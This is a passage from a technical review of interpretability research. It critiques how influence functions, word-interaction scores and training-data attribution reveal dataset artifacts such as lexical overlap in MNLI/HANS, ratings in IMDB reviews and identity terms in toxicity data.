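In 2021, Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested whether other ways of ranking training examples also reveal the overlap artifact. They sampled 1,000 HANS pairs and kept those that their BERT classifier wrongly labelled as entailment, where reliance on overlap is most likely. They then averaged the lexical overlap of the top-ranked training pairs.

| Ranking | Top example | Top 10 |
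|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Influence function | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Representer points | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Feature dot product | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| RelatIF | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Feature cosine | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Feature distance | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Plain influence functions were barely better than random choice. Pezeshkpour and colleagues conclude that similarity methods tend to reveal more overlap than gradient methods, but in the table, the difference seems to lie in how the methods treat vector length. The four rankings that scored 0.55 or more either ignore the length of the vectors they compare or, in the case of feature distance, penalise a large difference in length. In the other four, a long enough vector can rank at the top even if it only slightly resembles the test input.

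In *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) traced the problem to a few training examples with very large gradients. Averaged across their image, text and tabular datasets, the training example ranked highest by plain influence belonged to the predicted class only 37% of the time, compared with 99.6% for cosine similarity between gradients. In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) collected the five most influential training images for each of 10,000 test images. Plain influence returned only 4,869 different images, many of which the model fitted poorly, while the RelatIF method returned 26,430.

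Pezeshkpour and colleagues found the same fault in their own classifier. When they used MNLI training examples as test inputs, plain influence almost never ranked an example as the most influential on its own prediction, while RelatIF did so 92.5% of the time. A list of influential examples that hardly changes with the test input cannot explain why the model misjudged that input, so the 0.44 mostly reflects a few unusual training pairs.

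The two studies also measure different things. Han and colleagues fit a curve to all 10,000 training pairs, so both ends of the ranking count, while Pezeshkpour and colleagues average only the ten highest. The curve is shallow. With c = 0.00328 and the linear term left out, it rises by 0.08 at five standard deviations from the mean and by 0.33 at ten. If influence scores followed a normal distribution, the top ten would lie about 3.4 standard deviations out, where the rise is only 0.04, the same as the difference between 0.44 and 0.40.

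This match may be a coincidence. A few extreme examples usually dominate plain influence scores, and the curve predicts much more overlap for an example far from the mean. A handful of pairs could also determine the fitted value of c, because an example ten standard deviations from the mean has s² = 100, while the average is 1.

Outliers cannot explain all of Han and colleagues' results, though. If the same training pairs had been at the ends of every ranking, c would have been about the same for all inputs, but it was five times as large for HANS as for natural pairs. Their influence rankings therefore depended more on the test input than Pezeshkpour and colleagues' did. The cause of this difference is unclear. Han and colleagues computed influence over several layers. Pezeshkpour and colleagues used only the output layer, but they found that adding layers changed their rankings little.

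The results near 0.56 are less independent than they look. For a linear output layer, Hanawa and colleagues show that

gradient cosine = cos(r, r′) · cos(f, f′)

where f and f′ are the two examples' features, and r and r′ are the differences between the model's probabilities and the correct labels. With two labels, cos(r, r′) is always +1 or −1. Gradient cosine is then just feature cosine with a minus sign for examples that have the opposite label. The 0.56 for gradient cosine and the 0.56 for feature cosine are therefore close to being one result.

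Part of the rise from 0.40 to 0.56 may also come from labels. Gradient cosine returns almost only entailments for these inputs, while the random baseline mixes both labels, and entailments have more overlap in general.

A trained BERT classifier places the HANS pairs it misjudges close to training pairs with higher overlap than average. General similarity in meaning is not enough to explain this. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues repeated the similarity rankings with Sentence-BERT, a sentence-comparison model they had not trained on this task, the top examples had overlaps between 0.38 and 0.41, no better than random.

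### Necessary but not sufficient

Han and colleagues say that finding an artifact in the most influential examples is necessary but not sufficient for concluding that the model used it. The logistic model with overlap as its only feature shows why it is not sufficient. Suppose its training data contain as many entailments as non-entailments at every level of overlap. The best weight for overlap is then zero, and the model gives every pair an entailment probability of 0.5. Training pairs with complete overlap have an influence of +0.5 or −0.5 on the same test pair, and those with an overlap of 0.1 have an influence of +0.05 or −0.05. The curve rises at its ends as before, even though the model's output does not depend on overlap. This happens because an influence score measures the effect of giving an example more weight, and giving more weight to a pair with complete overlap would change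 how the model uses overlap.

A follow-up by two of the same researchers, *Influence Tuning* (Han and Tsvetkov, 2021), removes the problem with labels by comparing only training examples with the same label as the example being explained. Han and Tsvetkov trained BERT to separate short texts from long ones, after giving each text a marker that matched its length 90% of the time. They measured influence with gradient cosine, on a scale from −1 to 1, to keep outliers from dominating the ranking. For a typical long text, other long texts with the same marker had an average influence 0.15 higher than those with the other marker.

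Even this comparison shows only that the marker affects which examples the model treats as similar. Han and Tsvetkov show that gradient cosine between examples with the same label can reduce to the similarity of their embeddings, and an embedding can contain information that the output ignores. They provide stronger evidence by training models to reduce such differences in influence. These models relied less on the misleading patterns than models trained with an established alternative.

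Whether the condition is necessary depends on the quality of the ranking. If a model relies on a pattern, a perfect ranking should generally include examples that taught it the pattern. But the plain influence rankings by Pezeshkpour and colleagues gave almost no sign that their classifier used overlap, even on inputs where its errors suggest that it did. A pattern can also be present in influential examples without standing out from everything else in them. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues inverted a numerical rating in the text of film reviews, up to 38% of predictions flipped. Yet the five most frequent words in the influential reviews never included a rating, even though they ranked the reviews with RelatIF.

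Pezeshkpour and colleagues also object that Han and colleagues knew which artifact they were looking for. The curve can measure overlap or negation only after someone thinks to plot that pattern. Once someone suspects a pattern, changing it in the test input and running the model again tests more directly whether the model uses it.

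## Word interactions observed in sentiment models and large language models

When there is no known rule to check interaction scores against, researchers usually show a model's strongest scores and explain why they make sense. These examples are easy to believe when they match what readers already know about English. Some researchers also change the text or the prompt around it, which tests more than whether the scores look reasonable.

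### One sentence, two models

Janizek and colleagues applied Integrated Hessians to two sentiment models. The method measures how much each word contributes to another word's Integrated Gradients score. They fine-tuned DistilBERT on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank and trained a convolutional network, an older and simpler design, from scratch. DistilBERT classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, while the convolutional network classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. The convolutional network's interactions were mostly negative, including those of "movie" with "not" and with "bad".

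Part of this result follows from the method, because the scores must add up to the change in output from the baseline. A model that classifies the sentence as positive will therefore usually have some positive scores. DistilBERT's positive score for "not" and "bad" is more informative. It suggests that the convolutional network fails on negated adjectives, but Janizek and colleagues only display the scores. Running both models on "not terrible", "not awful" and "not good" would be a simple test.

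They offer negation as one reason DistilBERT is more accurate on validation reviews (90.7%, compared with 82%). One sentence cannot show how much of that gap negation explains, especially since DistilBERT also had the advantage of pretraining.

Another example is "painfully funny". "Painfully" has a negative Integrated Gradients score but a positive interaction with "funny". The interaction may only cancel the negative word, so it doesn't show that the model rates the phrase above "funny" alone. Suppose "painfully" contributes −0.5, "funny" contributes +0.9 and their interaction adds +0.5. The phrase then scores 0.9, the same as "funny" alone. If the interaction added +0.8, the phrase would score 1.2. Deleting "painfully" and running the model again would show which case is closer to the model's behavior.

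The third example is saturation, where each additional negative adjective has less effect than the one before. The adjectives therefore interact positively with one another, although each interacts negatively with "movie", the word they describe.

The same pattern can appear in a model with no interactions if the scores explain a probability, because a probability cannot fall below zero. Suppose a model starts at 50% positive and each negative adjective lowers the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), by 3. One adjective gives a probability of 4.7% and two give 0.25%. The second difference is 0.0025 − 0.047 − 0.047 + 0.5 ≈ +0.41, even though the effects on the log-odds add up.

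This cannot be the whole explanation for DistilBERT. Adding three more negative adjectives to "a bad movie" raised the model's log-odds for a negative label only from 6.26 to 6.44, so the network itself gives the extra adjectives little weight. This result also supports the saturation reading by comparing two complete sentences, one an edited version of the other. The other two examples include no such change to the text.

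### Prompts

Large language models write long answers, so researchers must first choose which output to explain. Baniecki and colleagues average over up to 100 generated tokens. They applied their directional scores to Google's open model Gemma 3 and found strong links between "honey" and "butter" in a prompt about a vegan recipe. In a radiology prompt, the presence of "embolism" raised the score of "pulmonary", while removing "pulmonary" would raise the score of "embolism".

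Baniecki and colleagues also checked how many human-labelled word pairs the method recovered, but this measures plausibility, not faithfulness. One of the strongest links in the radiology prompt joined "class" and "ify", two pieces of one word, which reveals little about how the model handles the request. The researchers call this part of their work a qualitative showcase of a few prompts.

Language models can change their answers when only the format of a prompt changes, a known weakness that Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*. In one example, a model was asked which animal does not lay eggs (chickens, dogs, frogs or turtles), and changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template switched its answer from dogs to chickens.

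Qin and colleagues treat the template as fixed background and mask every combination of words in the question and the options. They split the log-odds of the correct answer into one effect for each group of words. An "AND" effect, which is the same quantity as a synergy, applies only when all the words in the group are present. An "OR" effect applies when at least one is present, as with "terrible" and "awful" in a complaint about a restaurant. OR effects describe saturation compactly. If either word alone lowers the output by 1 and both together also lower it by 1, describing this takes three AND effects (−1, −1 and +1) but only one OR effect.

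They found that few effects are large, and the strongest 3% to 5% reproduced the model's outputs with little error. This is better evidence that the effects are faithful than their argument that the effects add up to the model's output for every masked input. The method rewrites 2ⁿ outputs as sums, so the effects would add up even for a table of random numbers. The strongest effects can still be numerous, since the question about eggs has 13 input words and therefore 16,384 possible effects, 3% of which is about 490.

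Qin and colleagues compare two templates by taking each interaction that is strong under at least one of them and dividing the change in its score by the average of the two scores' absolute values. In the question about eggs, the score for "lay" and "eggs" moved from 0.6242 to 0.6076, a relative change of 0.03. The score for "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" moved from 0.5175 to −0.0594, a relative change of 2. This is the maximum, and any change of sign produces it, however small.

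Across 50 open models, the average of this measure on two multiple-choice benchmarks, ARC and MMLU, ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3. The tests used five templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. Even the lower figure is large, because an interaction that kept its sign would have to lose more than three quarters of its strength to reach 1.268.

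When the model's answer changed between templates, about half of the strong interactions reversed sign, and at most 6.8% kept the same sign and roughly the same size. Most strong interactions were also unstable when the answer stayed the same. Qin and colleagues conclude that comparing answers misses much of a model's instability.

However, two unrelated sets of scores, each as likely to be positive as negative, would also differ in sign about half the time. The new template may have reorganised the model's computation, or the scores may be too noisy to compare. Noise affects larger groups more, because a synergy score for k words combines 2ᵏ outputs. Suppose a new template shifts each output by an independent random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. The standard deviation of the shift in the score is then 0.1 × √4 = 0.2 for a pair of words and 0.1 × √256 = 1.6 for eight words.

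This could partly explain why interactions among many words were the least stable. Qin and colleagues divide the output into AND and OR effects in a way that favours sparse explanations, which may remove some of the noise. But many of the masked inputs contain only fragments of a question, and a template could change how a model responds to those fragments without changing how it handles the full question.

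The comparisons between models are more convincing because the same noise affects both models to some extent. Interactions were more stable in instruction-tuned models than in base models, in larger models than in smaller ones, and in dense models than in mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Adding worked examples to the prompt also made interactions more stable, and most of the gain usually came from the first example. In each case, stability improved most for interactions among few words. The pattern was the same on open-ended tasks and with paraphrased instructions.

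Changing the template is an intervention, so it shows that formatting alters both the answers and the scores, but not that the four-word interaction with "NOT" caused the wrong answer about eggs. Testing that would require changing the negation itself, for example by asking which animal gives birth to live young, and checking whether the error disappears.

### Fine-tuning

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs*, compared interaction scores before and after supervised fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on prompts with desired answers. They tracked AND and OR interactions in Qwen2.5, Llama and Gemma models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on datasets about emotions, legal reasoning and general instructions.

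Zhang and colleagues sorted interactions into those that fine-tuning removed, preserved or added. Most removals happened within about the first 1,000 steps. The removed interactions mostly involved many words, and their positive and negative effects almost cancelled out. The preserved ones involved fewer words and mostly pushed the model towards the target answer. Later training added many interactions that resembled the removed ones. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning mainly removes noise for a short time, after which the model begins to overfit.

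They support the label "noise" with three measurements, which show that the effects of the removed interactions cancel, that their average contribution is small, and that they predict the target token poorly. But all three depend on the same signed sum. If the effects add up to nearly zero, the average contribution is nearly zero and the predicted probability is close to 50%, whatever the individual effects are.

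Cancellation between effects is also a poor sign of noise. In the toy model, the effects for "not bad" are −0.2, −0.8 and +1.6. They sum to 0.6, and their absolute values sum to 2.6, so only 23% of the total effect remains after cancellation. Yet all three effects are real, and the model handles negation through this cancellation.

Zhang and colleagues also call an interaction generalisable if a language model with a different architecture has the same interaction with the same sign. Almost none of the removed interactions generalised, while more than half of the preserved ones usually did (weighted by strength). *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) similarly found that interactions shared by two language models had much stronger effects than unshared ones, which more often involved many words. Strong effects are easier to detect in both models, so some of this difference would appear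 even if weaker interactions were equally real.

Models can agree on a pattern that is only an artifact. All four models that McCoy and colleagues trained on MNLI relied on lexical overlap, so a researcher looking for interactions shared across models could mistake that artifact for reliable knowledge.

The evidence for sparsity is more direct. Zhang and colleagues cite 50 to 150 interactions as typical for one input, and most interactions were close to zero in the 20 randomly selected inputs they checked. All these measurements use masked inputs, and none test edits that preserve or deliberately change a sentence's meaning. They advise stopping fine-tuning early, partly because the later interactions increased along with the gap between training and test loss. Both can grow as training continues, so the correlation does not show that these interactions caused the overfitting.

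### Metaphors in inference

Natural language inference becomes harder to explain when one sentence is metaphorical. *Investigating the Impact of Conceptual Metaphors on LLM-based NLI through Shapley Interactions* (Sengupta, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) used 750 entailments and 750 contradictions with a metaphor in the hypothesis. One example pairs the premise "The faculty meeting was highly aggressive" with the hypothesis "The faculty meeting was a war".

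They tested whether models do better when the prompt names the metaphor's source domain (conflict), its target domain (discussion) or both, and whether a written explanation helps. They ran every combination of these additions on five language models, with and without ten worked examples. Here are the F1 scores of two models without worked examples.

| Added to the two sentences | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.3 70B |
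|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.632 | 0.903 |
| Source domain | 0.547 | 0.814 |
| Target domain | 0.681 | 0.793 |
| Explanation | 0.839 | 0.849 |
| Source and target | 0.643 | 0.786 |
| Source and explanation | 0.803 | 0.794 |
| Target and explanation | 0.833 | 0.586 |
| All three | 0.845 | 0.946 |

For Mistral, the explanation alone adds 0.207, and no interaction among the additions is larger than about 0.05. Sengupta and colleagues computed interactions only for their two smallest models, but the same arithmetic gives a very different result for Llama 70B. Each addition lowers its score, and so does each pair, but all three together raise it. The three-way interaction is

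0.946 − (0.786 + 0.794 + 0.586) + (0.814 + 0.793 + 0.849) − 0.903 = +0.333

Much of this comes from the unusually low 0.586. Small changes to a prompt can have large effects, so the experiment needs to be repeated with other wordings.

These comparisons intervene on the prompt, so they show what the additions changed. In their summary, Sengupta and colleagues write that the explanation improved F1 in all settings, but adding it alone did so in only four of ten. Adding only the source domain lowered F1 in all ten, though in seven the best result included at least one domain, usually along with the explanation. The explanations were written to justify the correct label, so they may help by revealing that label.

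The evidence about individual metaphors is weaker. Sengupta and colleagues divided the sentences into phrases and showed the Shapley values and interactions for particular predictions. In the faculty meeting example, "a war" and its source domain had high values in Mistral, which the researchers take as a sign of humanlike metaphorical reasoning. But the model may simply associate "conflict/violence" with "aggressive". Supplying a wrong source domain, or replacing "a war" with a literal phrase, would help distinguish these explanations.

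The researchers' error analysis has a problem with the signs of interaction scores. In one example that a small Llama model got wrong, the premise describes a candidate as gentle with his opponent, and the hypothesis says he "torpedoed onto his opponent mercilessly". The researchers interpret the negative interaction between the explanation and the metaphor as harmful. But they define negative scores as evidence for contradiction, which appears to be the correct answer here.

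### From one prediction to many errors

Displaying word interactions can reveal a difference between two models or suggest why one prediction went wrong. Showing that a pattern causes errors across a dataset also requires measuring how often the pattern occurs and testing whether removing it corrects the errors.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, compared right and wrong answers at that scale. They asked a language model to choose between two scientists from a description, masked every combination of keywords, and measured how the model's preference changed. In wrong answers, 19.3% of keyword pairs competed, meaning the two words favoured different scientists, compared with 13.7% in correct answers.

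Competition is not a word interaction, however, since two main effects with opposite signs are enough to produce it. The categories that do require an interaction were about equally common in wrong and correct answers. Redundant pairs made up 9.2% of pairs in wrong answers and 9.5% in correct ones, and synergistic pairs made up 0.6% and 0.7%. Errors were therefore associated with conflicting clues rather than with more frequent interactions between clues. This association could partly reflect question difficulty, because a hard question is likely to contain clues for both scientists.

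Tong and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect wrong answers from the effects of masking. It uses each keyword's effect in the full question and its effect after another influential keyword is removed. The difference between these two effects is a second difference, so the classifier has information about interactions even though it does not report an interaction score. With Llama 3.1 8B, it rated a random wrong answer as more likely to be wrong than a random correct one 79.4% of the time. This rose to 91.0% for questions where a separate check showed that the model had learned the relevant facts. The classifier can therefore predict errors on questions it has not seen, but this does not show that interactions caused them.

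The paper's strongest causal evidence comes from changing the training data. The researchers invented 50 pairs of people who shared most of their facts, then varied how often further training linked a shared fact to one person rather than the other. As this imbalance grew, all three models tested increasingly favoured the person more often linked to the fact. In Ministral 3, the measured preference rose from 0.013 to 0.564.

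The experiment shows that a model's answers can change with the frequency of a single association. A comparable test for "not bad" would vary the number of training reviews that contain the phrase, keep the total counts of "not" and "bad" fixed, and measure errors on new reviews with negated adjectives.

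## Case studies of finding artifacts in real datasets

Pezeshkpour and colleagues designed training-feature attribution to find unsuspected artifacts, whereas Han and colleagues' curve can only test for an artifact that someone already suspects. Training-feature attribution highlights the words inside influential training examples. Pezeshkpour and colleagues tried it on four datasets, two with known artifacts and two in which they hoped to find new ones, and also ran a small user study.

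### From influential examples to a list of words

The procedure has four steps.

1. Choose a validation set, either an ordinary held-out sample or a small set of deliberately difficult examples.
2. For each prediction, rank the training examples and score the words inside the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked ones.
3. Look for a pattern. For single-word artifacts, combine the word scores from many training examples into one list. For abstract artifacts, read the highlighted examples.
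4. Edit the pattern in test inputs and check whether the predictions change.

The second step can combine different rankings with different saliency methods. One version ranks training examples with RelatIF and then takes the gradient of the influence score with respect to each training word, as Koh and Liang did with their hospital patient data. Another ranks training examples by the distance between their features and those of the test input.

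There are also two ways to make the list of words. The simpler one takes the word with the highest saliency score from each training example and counts how often each word comes up. The other trains a logistic regression classifier to tell the most influential examples from the least influential ones by the words they contain, then lists the words with the largest weights. It doesn't use saliency scores. If "!" is common in the tweets that most influence a toxicity prediction and rare in the least influential ones, it gets a large weight.

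Both lists contain only single words, so a phrase such as "not bad" could appear only as two separate entries that a reader would have to recombine. The highlighted examples can show a combination of words, but the reader has to recognise it.

Some tools for large language models resemble parts of this procedure. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) presents an interface showing a heat map of the prompt alongside similar documents from the training data of OLMo, an open model. The interface finds these documents by comparing text embeddings, so a listed document may have had no influence on the answer. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* highlights tokens inside training texts, such as first-person narration in an example about style. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) combines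 the highest token scores in each document to rank documents better. The last two papers use token scores to explain or improve a ranking, not to search for artifacts.

### Ratings in film reviews

Some reviews on the film site IMDB include a score such as "6/10", so a sentiment model can use the number instead of the text. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on 5,000 reviews and tested it on 100 that all contained a rating. Removing the rating changed 9% of the predictions. Replacing it with ten minus the rating, so that 1 became 9, changed 34%, and writing 1 in positive reviews and 10 in negative ones changed 38%. The rest of the review was therefore usually enough to preserve the prediction, but a contradictory rating often changed it.

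It is debatable whether the rating is an artifact. Reviewers write ratings such as "2/10" to express their opinion, so ratings would predict sentiment in almost any collection of reviews. Pezeshkpour and colleagues consider the rating an artifact because they see the task as judging sentiment from the text alone.

Each method then produced five words per test review, and the researchers checked whether these included a number from 1 to 10. The table also gives results for HANS, which the next case explains.

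| Method | IMDB: rating in the top five words | HANS: top word is in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.7% | 16.7% |
| Gradient saliency | 64% | not applicable |
| Integrated Gradients | 78% | not applicable |
| RelatIF alone | 0% | 32.0% |
| RelatIF and gradients | 98% | 37.9% |
| RelatIF and Integrated Gradients | 78% | 39.5% |
| RelatIF and word classifier | 48% | not applicable |
| Feature distance and gradients | 84% | 71.6% |
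| Feature distance and Integrated Gradients | 53% | 80.9% |
| Feature distance and word classifier | 99% | not applicable |

Highlighting helped RelatIF, which rose from 0% to 98% with gradients. But only three of the six combinations did better than Integrated Gradients applied directly to the test review, and two did worse than plain gradients. Replacing RelatIF with feature distance raised the result with the word classifier from 48% to 99% but lowered it with Integrated Gradients from 78% to 53%. Someone looking for an unknown artifact would not know which combination to trust.

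The 99% may also depend less on BERT than it seems. A trained sentiment classifier separates positive from negative reviews in its features, so the reviews closest to a positive one are probably mostly positive and the most distant ones mostly negative. A word classifier that separates these two groups is therefore similar to an ordinary sentiment classifier, which could give ratings large weights whether or not BERT used them. Training the same word classifier directly on the sentiment labels would show how much of the 99% depends on BERT.

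### Lexical overlap in HANS

Pezeshkpour and colleagues examined HANS pairs that a classifier trained on 10,000 MNLI pairs had wrongly labelled as entailment. Single-word saliency has trouble with these pairs because every word of the hypothesis fits the overlap rule. For example, if the premise is "The senator near the lawyer danced", the hypothesis is "The lawyer danced", and the model adds the same amount for each hypothesis word that also appears in the premise, a correct heat map would give all three hypothesis words the same score. The heat map would look the same if the model gave equal weight to every hypothesis word and ignored the premise.

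In the premise, only "senator" and "near" would stay blank, because they have no match. A reader could easily take this to mean that the model had picked out the words that matter for the hypothesis.

Training pairs offer a clearer contrast because their hypotheses usually contain words that the premise lacks. In an example from the paper, the premise is "The red oak tree" and the hypothesis is "Red oak yeah". If the heat map highlights "red" and "oak" in both sentences but not "yeah", a reader can see that the highlighted words are the repeated ones.

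This advantage comes from partial overlap, which ordinary test pairs also have, so a heat map of a natural MNLI test pair could show the same contrast. An interaction score could even reveal the rule on the HANS pair itself, because it would be high for each word and its copy and zero for unmatched words. The comparison includes neither the MNLI heat map nor the interaction score.

The researchers counted a retrieved training pair as a success if its top-scoring word occurred in both sentences. Feature distance scored 71.6% and 80.9%, compared with 37.9% and 39.5% for RelatIF. This difference may come from the highlighting rather than the retrieved pairs, because the gradient of a distance can pick out different words from the gradient of an influence score. In the separate comparison of rankings by Pezeshkpour and others, the top ten pairs had almost the same overlap under both methods.

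The measure is also lenient. It counts a highlighted "the" as a success if the word occurs in both sentences, although nobody would infer an overlap rule from that.

### "White" and punctuation in tweets

The third dataset contains 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or non-toxic. Earlier research had found that toxicity classifiers tend to give higher scores to tweets in African American Vernacular English. Pezeshkpour and colleagues looked for unknown artifacts in this data, starting from tweets their classifier got wrong. Reading the most influential training tweets did not reveal any artifacts.

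They then combined word scores across the misclassified tweets, leaving out words from a hate speech lexicon because those are legitimate signs of toxicity. To check the results, they replaced each listed token with a mask and counted how often the prediction changed.

| Masked token | Predictions changed | Method that listed it |
|---|---|---|
| "white" | 33.3% | training-feature attribution |
| "you" | 13.6% | both |
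| "the" | 12.7% | saliency |
| "is" | 12.5% | training-feature attribution |
| full stop | 12.1% | saliency |
| colon | 11.1% | saliency |
| "@" | 10.5% | both |
| "!" | 7.6% | training-feature attribution |
| "&" | 7.1% | saliency |
| "trash" | 5.0% | training-feature attribution |
| random token | 1.8% | neither |

All ten tokens matter more than a random one. The two lists do about equally well on this test, with medians of 11.5% for training-feature attribution and 11.6% for saliency, and only "white" distinguishes them.

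The most striking result is hard to interpret because "white" and "trash" together form an insult. If the classifier responds to "white trash" as a phrase, masking "white" removes part of a legitimate clue, and the new prediction may be right for the edited tweet. If it responds to "white" alone, the word is probably an artifact. Masking one token at a time can't distinguish these cases, but the second difference could, because it compares the model's outputs with both words present, each one masked, and both masked. The lower figure for "trash" doesn't distinguish them either, because the two percentages cover different sets of tweets.

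It is also unclear whether these tokens raise the scores of tweets in African American Vernacular English, because the masking results show only that the classifier depends on the tokens.

### "The same as" in yes/no questions

BoolQ is a reading comprehension dataset in which a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a yes/no question. Pezeshkpour and colleagues trained a classifier on 8,000 examples and read the ones that most influenced its errors. These often had the same form as the test question. For "Is veterinary science the same as veterinary medicine?", the most influential training question was "Is thai basil the same as sweet basil?" When they applied the word classifier to test questions containing "same", that word had one of the ten largest weights for half of them.

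They then reworded every test question of the form "Is X the same as Y?" in two ways. Changing it to "Is X and Y the same?" keeps the meaning and should have changed no answers, but it changed 10% of them. Only 23% changed with "Is X different from Y?", even though this reverses the meaning and should have changed them all. Since the harmless rewording changed 10%, the reversal in meaning may account for only about 13 of those 23 percentage points.

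Pezeshkpour and colleagues suggest that the model may be using the form of the question in a way that does not reflect its meaning. A simpler explanation fits the results at least as well: the model mostly ignores the words "the same as". If it ignored them completely, neither rewording would change any of its answers. The influential questions may share this form because similar wording gives them similar features, not because the form determines the answer.

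The correct answer depends on an XOR interaction between words. It is "yes" if the question asks whether two things are the same and they are, or if it asks whether they differ and they do. Neither the question's wording nor the passage's facts are enough on their own to determine the answer. The classifier therefore seems to lack an interaction it needs, whereas on HANS it relies on one it should not use. Pezeshkpour and colleagues acknowledge that the form of the question does not correlate with either label, so it does not meet their definition of an artifact.

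### Did the validation set give the answer away?

The main objection to training-feature attribution is that it can find an artifact only by tracing predictions that the artifact affects. The test sets in these studies were likely to produce such predictions, since all 100 IMDB reviews contained a rating and McCoy and colleagues had built HANS to expose reliance on lexical overlap. Pezeshkpour and colleagues call the need for a good validation set the biggest caveat to their approach.

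The objection applies less to the tweets and BoolQ, where the search began with errors on held-out data. But the results there were also the least conclusive, so the strongest evidence for the method comes from tests where the researchers already knew the answer.

Statistics computed from the training data alone need no validation set or model. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much a word raises the probability of a label:

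PMI = log₂ [p(label | word) / p(label)]

The competency statistic instead tests whether a word's labels depart from an even split by more than chance would explain. If half of all reviews are positive, a word that occurs in three reviews, all positive, has a PMI of log₂(1/0.5) = 1. A word that occurs in 1,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, has a PMI of only 0.85. The competency statistic ranks the common word higher, at about 25 standard errors from an even split, compared with 1.7 for the rare word.

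In the IMDB test, the paper reports 20% for PMI and 0% for competency, but these scores are not directly comparable with the 99% figure. PMI produces a single list for the whole dataset, and 20% means that one of its top five words was a rating. If that list had accompanied every test review, PMI would have scored 100% by the measure used for the other methods. Competency ranked ratings among its top ten words and scored 0% only because the cut-off was five. PMI therefore found the artifact and competency came close, although both are much simpler than the other methods.

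PMI and competency cannot show whether a model uses a word, and they cannot reveal lexical overlap. Training-feature attribution partly avoids these limitations. In the tweets, PMI and competency also ranked "is", "trash", "the" and the full stop highly. Pezeshkpour and colleagues do not list "white" among these.

### UNMASK: search the data, then test the model

UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) also starts from the training data but is not limited to single words. GPT-4o reads small batches from 5,000 MNLI pairs without their labels and writes each pattern it proposes as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. Removing duplicates and faulty code reduced 625 proposals to 172, from which the pipeline selected ten whose association with a label also appeared in a separate part of the data.

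GPT-4o also makes the edits that remove each pattern, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the correct label has not changed. The researchers then use the trained classifier for the first time, to measure how far its probability for the associated label falls. Here are six of the ten patterns, with the changes for BERT in percentage points.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Change after removal | Models judged to rely on it |
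|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Overlap above 50% | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| Negation in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | BERT, RoBERTa |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT |
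| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | neither |

Despite the verdict in the last row, it is safer to call BERT's reliance on that pattern undecided. Removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability by about as much as removing some of the patterns that passed. But the test used only 27 pairs, and the researchers estimated that it had a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed. The general point still holds, because removing the pattern in the fifth row hardly changed RoBERTa's output, even though that pattern has an odds ratio of 5.39.

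The same comparison is evidence against label errors as the explanation for BERT's drop, because RoBERTa was tested on the same edited pairs and the errors should have affected it too. A human reviewer found that 45 of 50 edited MNLI pairs clearly kept their labels. If the other 10% really changed from contradiction to neutral, and BERT's probability fell by 60 points on each, this alone would lower the average by 6 points.

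When several patterns occur in one pair, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, which makes it harder to tell which part of the edit mattered. Each measured change is therefore an upper limit on the effect of one pattern. In one example, the pipeline counted four patterns as removed from a pair about temples in Nepal, including negation. However, the new hypothesis still contains a negation, since it says that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form". The pipeline missed it because its list of negation words includes "can't" but not "cannot".

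UNMASK handles combinations of words better than the list-based methods. Nine of its ten MNLI patterns compare or combine the premise and hypothesis, which PMI on single words cannot do. But UNMASK does not measure interactions. If removing "all" from the premise and "no" from the hypothesis lowers the contradiction score, the whole effect could come from removing "no". Removing each word separately, as well as both together, would show whether the model combines them.

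The search is also not fully open-ended, because the prompt to GPT-4o mentions word overlap and length ratios as examples of what a pattern may check. Four of the ten final patterns are of these two kinds. GPT-4o may also have learned about MNLI's artifacts from published research, so a dataset with lesser-known artifacts would be a better test.

UNMASK missed the ratings that appear in IMDB film reviews. Changing these ratings had altered up to 38% of predictions in a test by Pezeshkpour and colleagues, but UNMASK's ten patterns for film reviews all consist of sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". A rating is easy to describe in code, so the search either did not propose one or ranked it too low. The researchers could test eight of the ten patterns. Replacing the words while keeping the sentiment barely changed BERT's predictions, so BERT relied on none of the eight. Ravuru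 and Srivastava consider this the correct result because such words express the sentiment that the task measures. BERT may still rely on artifacts that are missing from the list.

UNMASK did better on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity. PMI's top ten words were all insults, while six of UNMASK's ten patterns contained terms for social groups, such as religions and ethnicities. These six patterns covered six of the eight groups that human annotators had marked. Training BERT to rely less on UNMASK's patterns raised its accuracy on its worst group from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 64.8% using PMI's words. With another training method, however, PMI's words worked better (69.3% compared with 66.0%).

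### Editing the highest-scoring word

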